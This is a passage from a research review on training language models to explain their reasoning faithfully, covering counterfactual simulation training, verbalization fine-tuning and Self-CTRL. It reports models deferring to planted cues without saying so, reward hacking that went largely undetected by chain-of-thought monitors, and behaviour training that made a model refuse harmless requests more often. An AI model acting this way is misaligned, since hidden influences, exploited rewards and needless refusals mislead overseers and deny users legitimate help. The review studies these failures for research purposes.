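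The earlier chain of thought that Hase and Potts print mentions the user's opinion, although they write that it didn't. The rest of the reasoning gives the opinion no role. A test that only counts mentions would have passed this chain of thought, even though the simulator could not infer from it that the opinion had decided the answer.

The user gets the same deferential answer as before, along with a clear statement of what the model would otherwise have said. That helps someone who monitors the model, but training the model to stop deferring would be better for a user who wanted honest advice.

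The new text also follows the rewriting instructions almost step by step, so the model has learned a script. False positives are uncommon, so it doesn't use the script indiscriminately. But we can't tell from the score whether the script describes how the model reached its answer before training. The untrained model may never have considered answering yes, whereas the trained one writes out the case for yes and then rejects it, so it may now reach the same answer in a different way.

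### Small gains with general counterfactuals

When a language model wrote the counterfactual questions, CST improved the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points. The chain of thought became more useful on two of the four datasets Hase and Potts tested. Its contribution to the simulator's accuracy rose from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 points on the justice part of ETHICS. If the overall gain on SNLI was 2 points, less than half of it came from better reasoning text.

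On the other two datasets, everyday moral judgments from ETHICS and legal questions from MMLU-Pro, the gain came from changes in the model's answers. The simulator became more accurate even without the chain of thought, because the model's answers to related questions had become easier to guess from its first answer. Hase and Potts describe this as better answer consistency. Explanation-consistency fine-tuning had a similar result, in which the answers changed but the explanations improved little. The weaker anchor, with only 20 percent of the counterfactual questions in the training data, may have let the answers change more, although the researchers didn't test this.

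CST with general counterfactuals did not improve the simulator's accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions, where it fell slightly with and without the chain of thought. Hase and Potts suggest that the method suits factual questions less well than tasks that require a repeatable way of reasoning. Knowing how a model answered one chemistry question may reveal little about what else it knows. The simulator's accuracy without the chain of thought also started much higher on MMLU, because the researchers had trouble finding questions on which the two models disagreed.

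The improvements can be slight, even in successful cases. In one example, a parent stops taking his son camping because the boy knows how to swim, and gpt-oss-120b judges that this reason makes no sense. In the counterfactual, the parent stops because the boy cannot swim, and the model rejects that reason too. Before training, the model wrote in its chain of thought only that knowing how to swim wouldn't prevent camping, and the simulator guessed that it would accept the opposite reason. After training, the model added a rather muddled remark that lacking the skill "would not be a prerequisite for attending", which was enough for the simulator to predict the second answer correctly.

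Another experiment suggests why the gains are so small. The researchers moved the cue into the counterfactual question, so that gpt-oss-20b, a smaller version of the model, had to describe how it would react to a cue it hadn't seen. If it guessed wrong, for example by explaining how it would treat a comment marking the right answer when the counterfactual question cited a professor, its explanation was useless to the simulator. General counterfactuals can change a question in many ways, so the model doesn't know what it needs to explain. People who read explanations also think of follow-up questions that the model can't foresee, so the weaker result may be closer to what they would experience.

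### New cues, new questions and dissuading cues

The six cues kept for testing include a Ouija board, a boss who will fire the user if there is no explanation of the answer, and a claim that the model gave a certain answer earlier. After training on the other six cues, gpt-oss-120b reached a G-mean of 81 percent on the test cues.

The skill also carried over to new datasets. The table gives G-mean in percent for gpt-oss-20b after training on MMLU with cues.

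| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (used in training) | 51.0 | 79.1 |
| ARC (school science) | 54.7 | 89.8 |
| ETHICS (everyday moral judgments) | 35.8 | 63.6 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 24.7 | 71.8 |

This is much stronger transfer than Cheah and colleagues found for most of their models. Their results did not rule out a shortcut, in which a model mentions an opinion whenever the opinion matches its answer. The shortcut would work badly here, because a fifth of the cues point to the correct answer, which a capable model would usually have chosen anyway. A model that reported the cue's influence in all those cases should have a false positive rate well above the 3 percent limit that Hase and Potts report for SNLI.

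Training on dissuading cues, which argue against an answer, failed to transfer to new questions. One such cue labels an option "# INCORRECT answer, do not show to LLM". Dissuading cues changed Qwen3-235B's answer nearly as often as persuading cues did (18 versus 22 percent of the time). Training on persuading cues raised G-mean on those cues from 34 to 72 percent, but training on dissuading cues raised G-mean on them only from 53 to 57 percent, even though the model learned its training examples perfectly and the test used the same four cues.

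The questions have only two options, so marking one as wrong gives the same information as marking the other as right. A model with a general ability to notice what influences its answers should handle both. Hase and Potts cite earlier findings that language models struggle with negation, but they don't establish the cause. The failure suggests that the model learned a narrower skill than the variety of unseen cues implies, perhaps how to recognize text that recommends the answer it gives.

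Training with cues also did not help with general counterfactuals, and training on general counterfactuals did not help with cues. Hase and Potts conclude that training may need a wide range of data to cover the situations that matter.

Larger models benefited more. On unseen cues, training raised the G-mean from 35 to 61 percent for the smallest Qwen3 model in the comparison, with 4 billion parameters, and from 35 to 70 percent for the largest, with 235 billion. The largest model did not clearly outperform the 30-billion-parameter model, which reported following cues more often, both when it had followed them and when it had not.

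Training usually lowered task accuracy by 1 to 2 points. The researchers expect that rewarding correct answers during training would remove this loss. In one run, gpt-oss-120b was trained on school science questions and tested on difficult science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, where its accuracy was 90.2 percent before training and 90.1 percent after.

### What prompting alone achieves

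Asking a model for faithful reasoning would be much easier than training it to reason faithfully. Hase and Potts tried four prompts on Qwen3-235B. One asked for general principles, another asked for an exhaustive account of the reasoning, and a third quoted Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness with a warning not to leave out anything important.

The most effective prompt told the model that a simulator would read its reasoning and try to predict its answer to a changed question, which might add or remove evidence or hints. This raised G-mean by 11.1 points, compared with 35.9 points for CST. The model could therefore already report some influences that it normally left out. The gain doesn't show that it would report them without being warned of a test.

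Instructions barely change gpt-oss-120b's reasoning style, so the researchers instead varied its "reasoning effort" setting, which controls how much it reasons before answering. More reasoning made little difference to G-mean, and CST beat the best setting by 35 points.

Prompting had also been of limited use in earlier attempts. In *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024) put examples of faithful reasoning into the prompt for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3. They measured faithfulness by cutting the chain of thought short and checking how the model's answer changed as they restored each step. When a model is asked for 5!, for example, its reasoning scores well if the model reaches 120 only after reading the full calculation, and badly if it gives 120 from the start.

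The examples improved faithfulness in nearly every setting, but often made the models less accurate. Ley and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on the most faithful chains of thought. This raised GPT-3.5's faithfulness score from 0.40 to 0.51 on logic puzzles, but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.62 on algebra problems. Fine-tuning Llama 3 on questions about common misconceptions made it more faithful but about 20 percent less accurate. Directly editing the model's internal activity did not significantly improve faithfulness.

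The researchers concluded that faithful reasoning was inherently difficult to obtain, but their test measures causal faithfulness, which is whether the answer depends on the chain of thought. A model that can answer without reasoning scores poorly even if its explanation is honest, which is why GPT-4 got low scores. CST's success with cues doesn't contradict these results, because a model can admit in its chain of thought that it is deferring to a professor even if it would have deferred without writing anything.

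### Rewriting compared with reinforcement learning

To find out how much the rewriting contributes, Hase and Potts compared CST with pure reinforcement learning on the same reward. For the reinforcement learning, they sampled eight chains of thought per question and used no rewritten examples. They trained gpt-oss-120b on MMLU with cues in both cases.

| | With rewriting | Reinforcement learning alone |
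|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a G-mean of 78 percent | 2 hours | More than 10 hours |
| G-mean on unseen cues | 81 percent | About 67 percent |
| Average length, 137 words before training | 133 words | 187 words |

Reinforcement learning has little to reward when a model hardly ever admits to following a cue, whereas rewriting supplies an example almost every time. If anything, the setup of the comparison favored reinforcement learning, because the researchers let the simulator reason before predicting, and reinforcement learning did very poorly without this.

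Reinforcement learning alone made the chains of thought longer, whereas it shortened them in Cheah and colleagues' experiment. The advantage of rewriting depends on how often it succeeds. With general counterfactuals, rewriting worked for at most 70 to 80 percent of the failures, so Hase and Potts combined it with extra sampling.

### The precursor: verbalization fine-tuning

The idea of rewriting chains of thought to admit a cue comes from verbalization fine-tuning (VFT), which Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The paper addresses reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards in a way its trainers didn't intend. Trainers can't foresee every flaw in a reward, so the researchers wanted models to state when they exploit one.

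The researchers first gave Llama 3.1 8B MMLU questions with and without a cue. They used two cues for training: a black square beside a wrong option, and a wrong answer inserted as if Llama had already given it, before they asked for its reasoning. When a cue changed the answer and the chain of thought didn't acknowledge this, Claude 4 Sonnet made the smallest possible edits to the reasoning Llama had written without the cue, so that it acknowledged the cue and ended with the wrong answer. When the cue had no effect, the researchers used the reasoning written without the cue. They then fine-tuned Llama on the results.

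The model then underwent reinforcement learning with a deliberately flawed reward. On 90 percent of the questions, it earned a reward for choosing the wrong answer that a cue pointed to. Five of the cues, including the Stanford professor, had not been used in the fine-tuning. The reward depended only on the answer, so the model earned nothing extra for admitting that it had followed a cue.

Turpin and colleagues measured how often the model followed a cue without admitting it:

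undetected rate = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those that admit it)

The table gives the results for the five cues that were new after fine-tuning.

| Percent | With VFT | Without VFT |
|---|---|---|
| Admits the cue, before reinforcement learning | 43 | 8 |
| Admits the cue, after reinforcement learning | 94 | 11 |
| Undetected, before reinforcement learning | 6 | 9 |
| Undetected, after reinforcement learning | 6 | 88 |

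Both models learned to follow the cues more than 99 percent of the time. A third model, which the researchers had first trained to ignore cues, learned to follow them just as readily and went undetected in 99 percent of cases.

The rise from 43 to 94 percent is striking because the reward didn't require it. Once the model had begun to exploit cues by reasoning openly about them, reinforcement learning apparently strengthened that pattern. But by the end, almost every answer followed a cue, so a model that always confessed would have been right almost every time. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on affected and unaffected answers, and guessing scores 50 percent. It rose from 68 percent to a peak of 77 during reinforcement learning, then fell to 57 as the model began confessing in nearly every case. The 94 percent therefore reflects a habit of confessing more than an ability to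 tell when a confession is due.

The admissions also became less informative. After fine-tuning, the model often gave both the answer suggested by the cue and the one its own analysis supported. After reinforcement learning, it mostly wrote statements like "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C", which don't show what it would have answered without the cue. Turpin and colleagues counted these statements as admissions.

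VFT lowered Llama's accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions from 73 to 70 percent. After reinforcement learning, accuracy was about 63 percent with VFT and 65 percent without it, so most of the drop came from the flawed reward. The researchers warn that VFT could backfire on harder tasks, where a model that has learned to discuss exploits in its reasoning might find some it would otherwise have missed.

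Hase and Potts compared CST and VFT by training gpt-oss-120b with each on MMLU. They tested both familiar and unseen cues and report that CST had better recall and a lower false positive rate. VFT uses a judge that checks whether the chain of thought names the cue as a reason, while CST requires the chain of thought to let a simulator predict the model's counterfactual answer. A vague remark about a hint can pass the judge without giving the simulator enough information to predict that answer. However, the comparison appears to cover only VFT's fine-tuning stage, and Turpin and colleagues got their highest rates of admission only after reinforcement learning.

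## Whether trained explanations follow the model's current behavior

CST remeasures the model's behavior every round to keep the training labels current. Guo and colleagues found that this may not always be necessary. They trained models on explanations of how the models had behaved before training, but the models' explanations afterward often fit their new behavior better than their old behavior. Imitating the training examples would not produce this result. The experiment builds on a comparison between two models that *Looking Inward* made in 2024 and that *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* later applied to explanations.

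### Training two models on the same behavior

A model might learn to predict itself just by finding patterns in its training examples, but any other capable model could learn the same patterns. To test for this, *Looking Inward* trained one model on records of its own behavior (the self-trained model) and a different model on the same records (the cross-trained model). If the self-trained model predicts new cases better, it has some advantage that the examples alone don't provide. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues had tried a similar comparison in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), with mixed but mostly positive results.

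The questions were simple. For example, a model had to name the second character of the response it would give to "Near the summits of Mount", without first reasoning or writing out that response. If it would continue with "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". Each model trained on about 30,000 examples from six datasets. The table gives accuracy on six other datasets.

| Model whose behavior is predicted | Self-trained | Cross-trained |
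|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5 percent | 31.8 percent (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4 percent | 36.6 percent (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behavior better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability cannot explain both results. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples. But with GPT-3.5, the advantage of self-prediction was only 0.8 percentage points.

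In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the self-trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behavior. They gave it no new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and the old behavior 21.7 percent of the time.

The advantage disappeared when models predicted whether a user would sway them. The researchers trained Llama to predict whether it would change its answer if the user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5 percent of the time, but a cross-trained GPT-4o was right 76.5 percent. Predictions about the influence of a user's opinion showed no advantage either. The models had an advantage in predicting their short, simple outputs, but apparently not in identifying what influenced them, which is what an explanation has to report.

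### Predicting the effect of a hint

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* covers three kinds of explanation. In the first, a model describes what kind of text activates a given feature, a pattern in a model's internal activity. In the second, it predicts how the output would change if researchers replaced part of that activity with activity from another input. In the third, it explains a decision: it reads a multiple-choice question from MMLU with a hint such as "The answer is B", and says whether and how its answer would change without the hint.

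To build the training data, the researchers asked the model each question with and without the hint and recorded both answers. They trained on about 12,600 questions and tested on about 1,400. The hint pointed to a random option and changed Qwen3-8B's answer on two thirds of the questions. They worded the hint differently for each model to get enough questions where the answer changed and enough where it stayed the same. For Llama-3.1-8B, they presented the hint as the answer to "the previous, unrelated question".

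An explanation is an exact match only if it is right about both whether the answer changes and what the answer would be without the hint. The table also scores these two parts separately. The score for whether the answer changes is the average of the F1 scores for changed and unchanged answers. F1 penalizes both missed cases and false claims.

| Percent | Exact match | Whether the answer changes | Answer without the hint |
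|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen explains Qwen | 83.4 | 87.0 | 90.6 |
| Llama explains Qwen | 58.1 | 70.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen explains Qwen, untrained | 8.9 | 44.4 | 35.3 |
| Llama explains Llama | 63.8 | 74.2 | 75.3 |
| Qwen explains Llama | 56.7 | 71.3 | 67.8 |
| Llama explains Llama, untrained | 8.1 | 33.4 | 15.5 |

Training had a large effect on the models' explanations. Before training, Qwen predicted a change in its answer only 8.6 percent of the time. Each model also explained its own decisions better than the other model could, which the researchers interpret as a sign that models have privileged access to information about themselves.

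But a model can easily find its own answer without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question. Llama, when explaining Qwen, has to guess what Qwen would answer, including Qwen's mistakes. This would give each model an advantage in explaining itself even if it could not observe how the hint had affected its answer. When Llama was the model being explained, the self-trained model's advantage was 7.5 points for the answer without the hint but only 2.9 points for whether the answer changes. The 2.9-point advantage is close to the result on "Are you sure?", where the self-trained model had no advantage. For Qwen, both advantages were large, at 19.0 and 16.5 points.

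*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) makes a broader objection to such comparisons. Two models may differ in their training data or built-in tendencies, which could make one of them better at predicting itself without introspection.

The results on internal features support this objection. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 when it described its own features, but the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 on the same features, and Qwen scored 70.3. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9. Its score rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a component to translate the smaller model's internal activity into the larger one's. So the advantage depends on how similar the two models are internally, and a closely related model can share it. A later experiment on real conversations found no sign of privileged access.

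Self-explanation also needed less data, although the researchers measured this only for feature descriptions. With 0.8 percent of the training data, Llama reached between 71 and 89 percent of its final scores in describing its own features. Qwen, whose final scores were lower, reached between 24 and 66 percent of them in describing Llama's features. We don't know whether models can learn to explain their decisions with as little data.

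In all three tasks, the correct explanations describe the original model, but training changes the copy that writes explanations. The researchers acknowledge that this is not strictly self-explanation. A model that explains the original Qwen with 83.4 percent accuracy may be better or worse at explaining its own current decisions.

### Explaining current behavior from old labels

Guo and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the hint experiment, measured whether a model's trained explanations describe its current behavior or its behavior before training. If the original model answers A with a hint and B without it, it is trained to explain that removing the hint would change its answer to B. After training, the model may no longer follow the hint and may answer B in both cases. The explanation it learned would then describe its old behavior. If it instead explains that its answer would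 remain B, it describes its current behavior, although no training example did so.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give the old explanations while also penalizing changes in its answers:

loss = −ln p(old explanation) + λ × D(old answers, current answers)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's current probabilities for each answer have moved from the original ones. If the original model gave A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, and the trained model gives each 0.5, D is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19. D is 0 if the probabilities haven't changed. The weight of the penalty, λ, was 1 in the main experiments.

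They trained a separate model for each of three tasks:

- **Hints.** The model answers MMLU questions with and without a hint, as in the earlier experiment.
- **Moral judgments.** The model judges people who describe a conflict on the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole and ask whether they were in the wrong. The cue is an instruction placed before the story.
- **Refusals.** The model receives harmless and harmful requests, and the cue describes the user, for example as a certified sex-education teacher. Another language model judges whether each response is a refusal.

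The first two tasks are meant to test sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. Guo and colleagues write that the cue in the moral judgment task is whether the story is presented in the first or third person. But the instruction in their appendix only asks the model to judge the person in the post, so a changed verdict is not clear evidence of sycophancy.

In all three tasks, the trained explanations matched the model's current behavior better than its original behavior, a pattern Guo and colleagues call introspective coupling. On hints, they matched current behavior about 88 percent of the time and original behavior 78.5 percent of the time. The gap comes entirely from cases where the two behaviors call for different explanations. In those cases, the explanations matched current behavior 79 percent of the time for hints, 82 percent for moral judgments and 63 percent for refusals.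 Guo and colleagues also found introspective coupling on the hint task in four other models, including Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b.

Refusals were harder partly because Qwen seldom changed its response. A user description almost never turned an answer into a refusal, and the trained model never learned to predict this change. The method needs a cue that affects the model's behavior in only some cases. Such cues can be hard to find when earlier training has made the behavior very stable.

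Without the penalty, the explanations instead fitted the old behavior better than the current one. The model's answers also changed much more during training on hints. The share of questions on which it kept its original answers both with and without the hint leveled off at about 86 percent with the penalty but fell to about 54 percent without it. The old labels in Cheah and colleagues' experiment therefore leave it unclear how well the explanations describe the trained models.

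### How wrong the training labels can be

Guo and colleagues suspected that the labels have to stay close enough to the model's current behavior throughout training. Even a weak penalty achieved this. On the hint task, coupling appeared once λ reached about 0.005, and stronger penalties didn't make the gap much larger.

They then varied how closely the training explanations matched the current model by writing new ones at every step, with a chosen share correct about that model and the rest deliberately wrong. Coupling held when at least 70 percent were correct. At 60 percent or less, the model's explanations became poor descriptions of both the current and the original model. The model's behavior had drifted equally far from the original regardless of the share of correct explanations, so that drift doesn't explain the difference.

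We can draw only limited conclusions from the 70 percent threshold, for two reasons. The correct labels described the current model, so it makes sense that the explanations fitted that model best. The experiment therefore measures how much label noise training can tolerate, not whether explanations can follow changes that the labels leave out. The researchers also had to use five times their usual learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters. At the usual rate, even very noisy labels did little harm.

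The result was more surprising when Qwen was trained on explanations of Llama-3.1-8B's behavior while the penalty kept Qwen's answers close to its original ones. Qwen's explanations still matched its own behavior better than they matched Llama's, even though the correct explanations for the two models agree on only 53 percent of questions, well below the supposed threshold. Labels from another model can therefore save work, but they make the explanations considerably less accurate. The match to Qwen's current behavior fell from 88 percent when all labels came from Qwen to 69 percent when all came from Llama.

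Other results also conflict with a simple rule about closeness. Guo and colleagues write in an abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML that coupling occurs "only when" the training explanations stay sufficiently similar to the model's behavior. But in the full paper, they report that higher learning rates made the model drift further from the behavior behind its labels, which widened the gap in favor of current behavior. When they trained a small set of additional parameters instead of the whole model, coupling appeared only if that set was large enough, even though the answers drifted in every case. They acknowledge that their account of when coupling occurs is incomplete.

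### When other training changes the model

Developers rarely train a model for one purpose at a time. *Looking Inward* reported that models lost the ability to predict their own behavior after fine-tuning on much more than 1,000 examples of new behavior, and early tests suggested that mixing in self-prediction examples would help. Guo and colleagues mixed explanation training with other training throughout.

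First, they taught Qwen answers to nonsense questions, such as which label the "Lomar schema" assigns to a "sorvian crystal specimen". These questions have no true answers, so the model could only have learned its answers in training. They also trained it to explain the effect of hints, but only on ordinary MMLU questions. It then explained the effect of hints with 90.5 percent accuracy on the nonsense questions and 79.8 percent on new ones for which it had not learned an answer. A model without the nonsense training could predict these answers only at chance level.

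On the new questions, the model followed the hint, so the hard part was predicting the arbitrary choice it would have made without one. The hint matched that choice about a quarter of the time, and the model could distinguish these cases from the others. Memorizing facts about itself would not have been enough, because it had not seen these questions before.

The researchers also tried more realistic training data. For the hint task, they added either real conversations between users and chatbots or replies rewritten to be warmer, which earlier work found makes models more sycophantic. For the refusal task, they added either general web text or examples of blunt refusals. All four datasets changed the model's behavior despite the penalty, and each time the explanations fitted the new behavior better than the old. The model also explained its own behavior better than a model without the additional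 training could explain that behavior, so the explanations did not succeed only because some behavior had stayed the same.

The researchers checked general abilities for two of these models. After hint training with added conversations, most scores stayed within about 2 points of the original. After refusal training with added web text, accuracy fell from 87.3 to 82.6 percent on grade-school mathematics and from 54.5 to 47.8 percent on a test of common misconceptions. There was no comparison run without the explanations, so we can't tell how much of the drop was due to explanation training.

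### Imitation, re-answering and drift

These results rule out the simplest kind of imitation, in which a model reproduces the explanations it was trained on. Such a model's explanations would still match the old labels after its behavior changed, and a Qwen model trained on Llama's explanations would describe Llama's behavior instead of its own.

These results don't show that the model observes what drove its answer. The prompt names the cue and asks what would happen without it, so the model could work out its answer to the question without the cue and compare the two answers. This strategy would automatically keep up with changes in behavior and would work on nonsense questions. *Looking Inward* suggests a similar mechanism, called self-simulation, in which the model internally works out its response and reports a property of it. The resulting explanation can still be faithful in the sense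 that counterfactual tests measure. But the strategy depends on knowing which part of the input to leave out. The models also wrote one-sentence explanations in a fixed format, and Guo and colleagues did not test whether training on one kind of cue helps with another.

An experiment on the model's internal activity suggests that the model reuses its own decision process when it explains its answers. Guo and colleagues took pairs of questions with the same hint, where the hint had influenced the model's answer to only one of them, and copied pieces of internal activity from one question to the other. Copies that shifted the model's answer also tended to shift its explanation. The correlation was 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty, 0.53 in the model trained without it, and 0.20 in the original model. When they looked at the answer without the hint instead, the relationship held in only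 one direction of copying, and they could not explain why.

If the same internal activity produces both the answer and the explanation, training on explanations could also change the answers. In the example with answers A and B, this coupling could have happened in two ways. The model might first have stopped following the hint and then described this correctly, or it might first have learned to say, wrongly, that the hint made no difference and then begun to answer accordingly.

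Guo and colleagues also checked whether the model's behavior had become easier to explain. They trained a fresh copy of Qwen on the trained model's behavior and explanations. The copy explained that model correctly 78.5 percent of the time, the same as the trained model's score on the original model's behavior, so the new behavior was no easier to learn. The behavior also had not collapsed into a few predictable answers. When Qwen was trained on explanations from Llama, its answers did not move toward Llama's, which is evidence against the idea that training explanations generally shift a model's behavior to match them.

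None of these checks rules out that the model's own mistaken explanations may have influenced its behavior. The evidence that explanations follow behavior is clearest in the experiments with additional training, where outside data changed the behavior and the explanations followed without new labels. Establishing the direction of the drift in the main experiments would require saving copies of the model during training and checking, for each question, whether the answer or the explanation changed first.

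## Self-CTRL: changing the explanation or changing the behavior

Guo and colleagues could not tell whether their model's answers had partly shifted to fit its explanations. In June 2026, researchers at MIT introduced Self-Consistency Training with Reinforcement Learning (Self-CTRL), which lets trainers choose whether to change the model's explanations or its behavior. The researchers trained the same small model both ways, so their results allow a direct comparison.

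The explanations in *Self-CTRL* are also more general than most in earlier experiments. The model states a rule for a class of inputs, such as requests that involve discrimination, instead of explaining one answer. A good rule lets a reader predict how the model will respond to those inputs.

### One objective with two parts

Let *x* be a request and *y* the model's response to it. Let *m* be a general question about how the model handles such requests, and *e* the explanation it gives in reply. The model writes *e* and *y* in separate sessions, without seeing one while writing the other. A consistency function φ(*e*, *y*) scores how well they fit together, and training tries to reduce this loss:

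loss = −E[φ(*e*, *y*)]

E stands for the average over all the explanations and responses the model might write. To reduce the loss, the trainers need its gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters. Because the model writes the two texts independently, the probability of a particular pair is p(*y* | *x*) × p(*e* | *m*). Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the gradient has two parts:

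gradient = −E[(∇ ln p(*y* | *x*) + ∇ ln p(*e* | *m*)) × φ(*e*, *y*)]

The first part makes responses that fit the explanation more likely, which is behavior training. The second makes explanations that fit the response more likely, which is explanation training. The researchers set the balance with a weight, λ:

loss = λ × behavior loss + (1 − λ) × explanation loss

At λ = 1 they train only the behavior, and at λ = 0 only the explanation.

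In an invented example, a model says 90 percent of the time that it refuses a certain kind of request, but refuses only 20 percent of the time. If φ is 1 when the claim and the response agree and 0 when they don't, its average is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. Behavior training would raise the refusal rate, and at 100 percent the average would be 0.90. Explanation training would make the model claim to refuse less often, and if it never claimed to refuse, the average would be 0.80. With λ = 0.5 both changes happen at once, so the model could end up either refusing or complying, with claims that match. The score doesn't indicate which outcome is better.

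The researchers sample a group of explanations and score each one against the model's most probable response. They also sample a group of responses and score each one against its most probable explanation. They then update the model with an algorithm similar to GRPO. The same parameters produce both kinds of text, so training one can also change the other. When the researchers train only the explanations or only the responses, they add a penalty that keeps the other close to what the original model wrote.

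### Reporting the bias of a coin

The first experiment used 100 named coins, each with its own probability of landing heads, between 0.1 and 0.9. Llama-3.1-8B learned to imitate the coins by writing sequences of heads and tails. It then had to explain each coin by writing a short computer function giving the coin's probability of heads. The researchers divided the coins into three groups.

| Coins | Examples of flips | Examples of the correct probability | Self-CTRL |
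|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 40 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 10 (held out) | Yes | No | No |

In this experiment, φ needs no judge. If the model writes *h* heads and *t* tails for a coin and states a probability *p* of heads, then:

φ = (*h* ln *p* + *t* ln(1 − *p*)) / (*h* + *t*)

For a sequence with 70 heads and 30 tails, stating a 0.7 probability of heads scores −0.61, stating 0.5 scores −0.69 and stating 0.3 scores −0.95. The score is highest when the stated probability equals the share of heads the model produced. The researchers used only explanation training and penalized changes in the flips.

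They measured accuracy with R², which compares the errors in the model's reports with the errors from guessing the average probability for every coin. Perfect reports score 1, and reports worse than guessing the average score below 0. R² is stricter than the correlation that Plunkett and colleagues used for reported weights. If three coins land heads 20, 40 and 60 percent of the time and a model reports 50, 70 and 90 percent, the correlation is 1 but R² is −2.4.

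Self-CTRL raised the R² between the model's stated probabilities and its own flips from 0.24 to 0.64 on the held-out coins, and from −0.23 to 0.65 on the 40 coins it used. For comparison, the researchers trained another model on the correct probabilities of all 90 coins that were not held out. That model reached 0.62 on the held-out coins, so Self-CTRL did about as well without being given the answers for 40 of the 90.

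The model's reports also moved closer to the coins' true probabilities, which training could not change. On the 40 coins, R² against the true values rose from −0.40 to 0.60. Changing the flips to match the reports would not explain this improvement. Better formatting doesn't explain it either, because the model had already learned the answer format from the first 50 coins.

The exact figures are uncertain because there were only ten held-out coins. Before Self-CTRL, the 40 coins and the ten held-out coins had received the same kind of training, but their scores were −0.23 and 0.24, respectively. Some of that gap may arise because the researchers spaced the held-out coins evenly across the range. The difference between 0.64 and 0.62 is therefore too small to justify preferring one method over the other.

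### Rules for refusing requests

The second experiment uses requests that a model might refuse, taken from SpecEval, a dataset that tests whether models follow principles such as avoiding discrimination or respecting privacy. The researchers grouped 46 principles into ten categories and trained Llama-3.1-8B on 756 requests from eight of them. For each category, the model had to describe in two or three sentences what it would not write, what it would write, and under what conditions.

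Because no formula can determine whether a response follows a rule written in ordinary language, the researchers used eight jurors, which were copies of the original Llama with different instructions. Four each favored a moral theory, such as utilitarianism, and the other four each rejected one of these theories. Each juror judged whether the response followed the rule, and φ was their average score. The researchers hoped that jurors with opposing views would disagree about a vague rule and agree about a precise one.

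In one example, the two kinds of training lead to different results. A user asks the model to read applicants' personal statements for signs of "cultural fit" and to point out minority candidates who might struggle with a university's traditional values. The original model's rule forbids content that promotes discrimination, but the model offers to help.

- After behavior training, the model refuses the request, and its rule still forbids hate speech and discriminatory behavior.
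- After explanation training, the model still offers to help, but its rule now forbids only things like instructions for suicide, recipes for explosives and the home addresses of public figures.

All eight jurors found both results consistent. Most people would prefer the first, because the original rule was good and the behavior was the problem. The second is more accurate than the original rule, but readers have to infer from an omission that the model will help with discriminatory screening.

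The researchers tested the rules with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the simulator. In one test, Gemini predicted whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, with and without reading the model's rules. Comparing the two sets of predictions gives the normalized simulatability gain (NSG). In another test, Gemini read a rule and wrote new requests that the model should refuse or accept under that rule. The researchers also measured how often the model complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety test, and how often it refused harmless requests from real conversations.

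| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | Explanation training | Mixed (λ = 0.5) | Behavior training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSG | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.66 | −0.29 |
| Refused when its rule said it would | 36% | 92% | 91% | 62% |
| Complied with HarmBench requests | 15% | Below 15% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Refused harmless requests | 1% or 3% | 3% | 7% | 10% |

The paper gives two different figures for how often the original model refused harmless requests. By either figure, behavior training made the model several times more likely to refuse them. Accuracy on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, stayed within about 2 points of the original 62 percent in every setting. The test used only 200 questions, so it could easily miss a loss of a few points.

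Explanation training had by far the largest effect on NSG. Without the rules, Gemini predicted about 73 percent of responses correctly both before and after this training. The original rules lowered its accuracy slightly, to about 71 percent. An NSG of 0.81 implies that the trained rules raised it from 73 percent to about 95 percent.

A rule that forbids only extreme requests suggests that the model will comply with most borderline ones, and this alone may explain part of the improvement. A comparison in which Gemini learned only the model's overall refusal rate would show how much the details of the rules add. The rise from 36 to 92 percent has a similar weakness, because Gemini wrote new test requests for each rule. After explanation training, these included a request for help engineering a deadly virus, which almost any model with safety training would refuse. Rules about extreme cases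 are easier to follow and may describe many other models equally well.

### Why behavior training lowered NSG

Behavior training made the model better at following its rules, but the rules became less useful for predicting what it does. NSG fell mainly because the model had become easier to predict without the rules. Gemini's prediction accuracy without them rose from 73.0 to 78.5 percent. The reported NSG implies that its accuracy with the rules was about 72 percent after training, close to the 71 percent before.

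The researchers suggest that the untrained rules were too vague to require any specific behavior. A model that learns to satisfy a vague rule becomes more cautious in general, which an observer would expect from any well-behaved chatbot. The researchers also acknowledge that the model may follow its rules on the training requests but not on new ones.

Another result suggests that the stated rule contributed little to the change in behavior. As a baseline, the researchers trained Llama to write responses that it would itself endorse, without showing the judge any rule. On the requests Gemini wrote from the model's rules, this baseline did slightly better than behavior training. The researchers think a stated rule can sometimes narrow the reward too much. But if training for general self-approval works about as well, an improvement in safety is weak evidence that the model has learned to follow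 its own rules.

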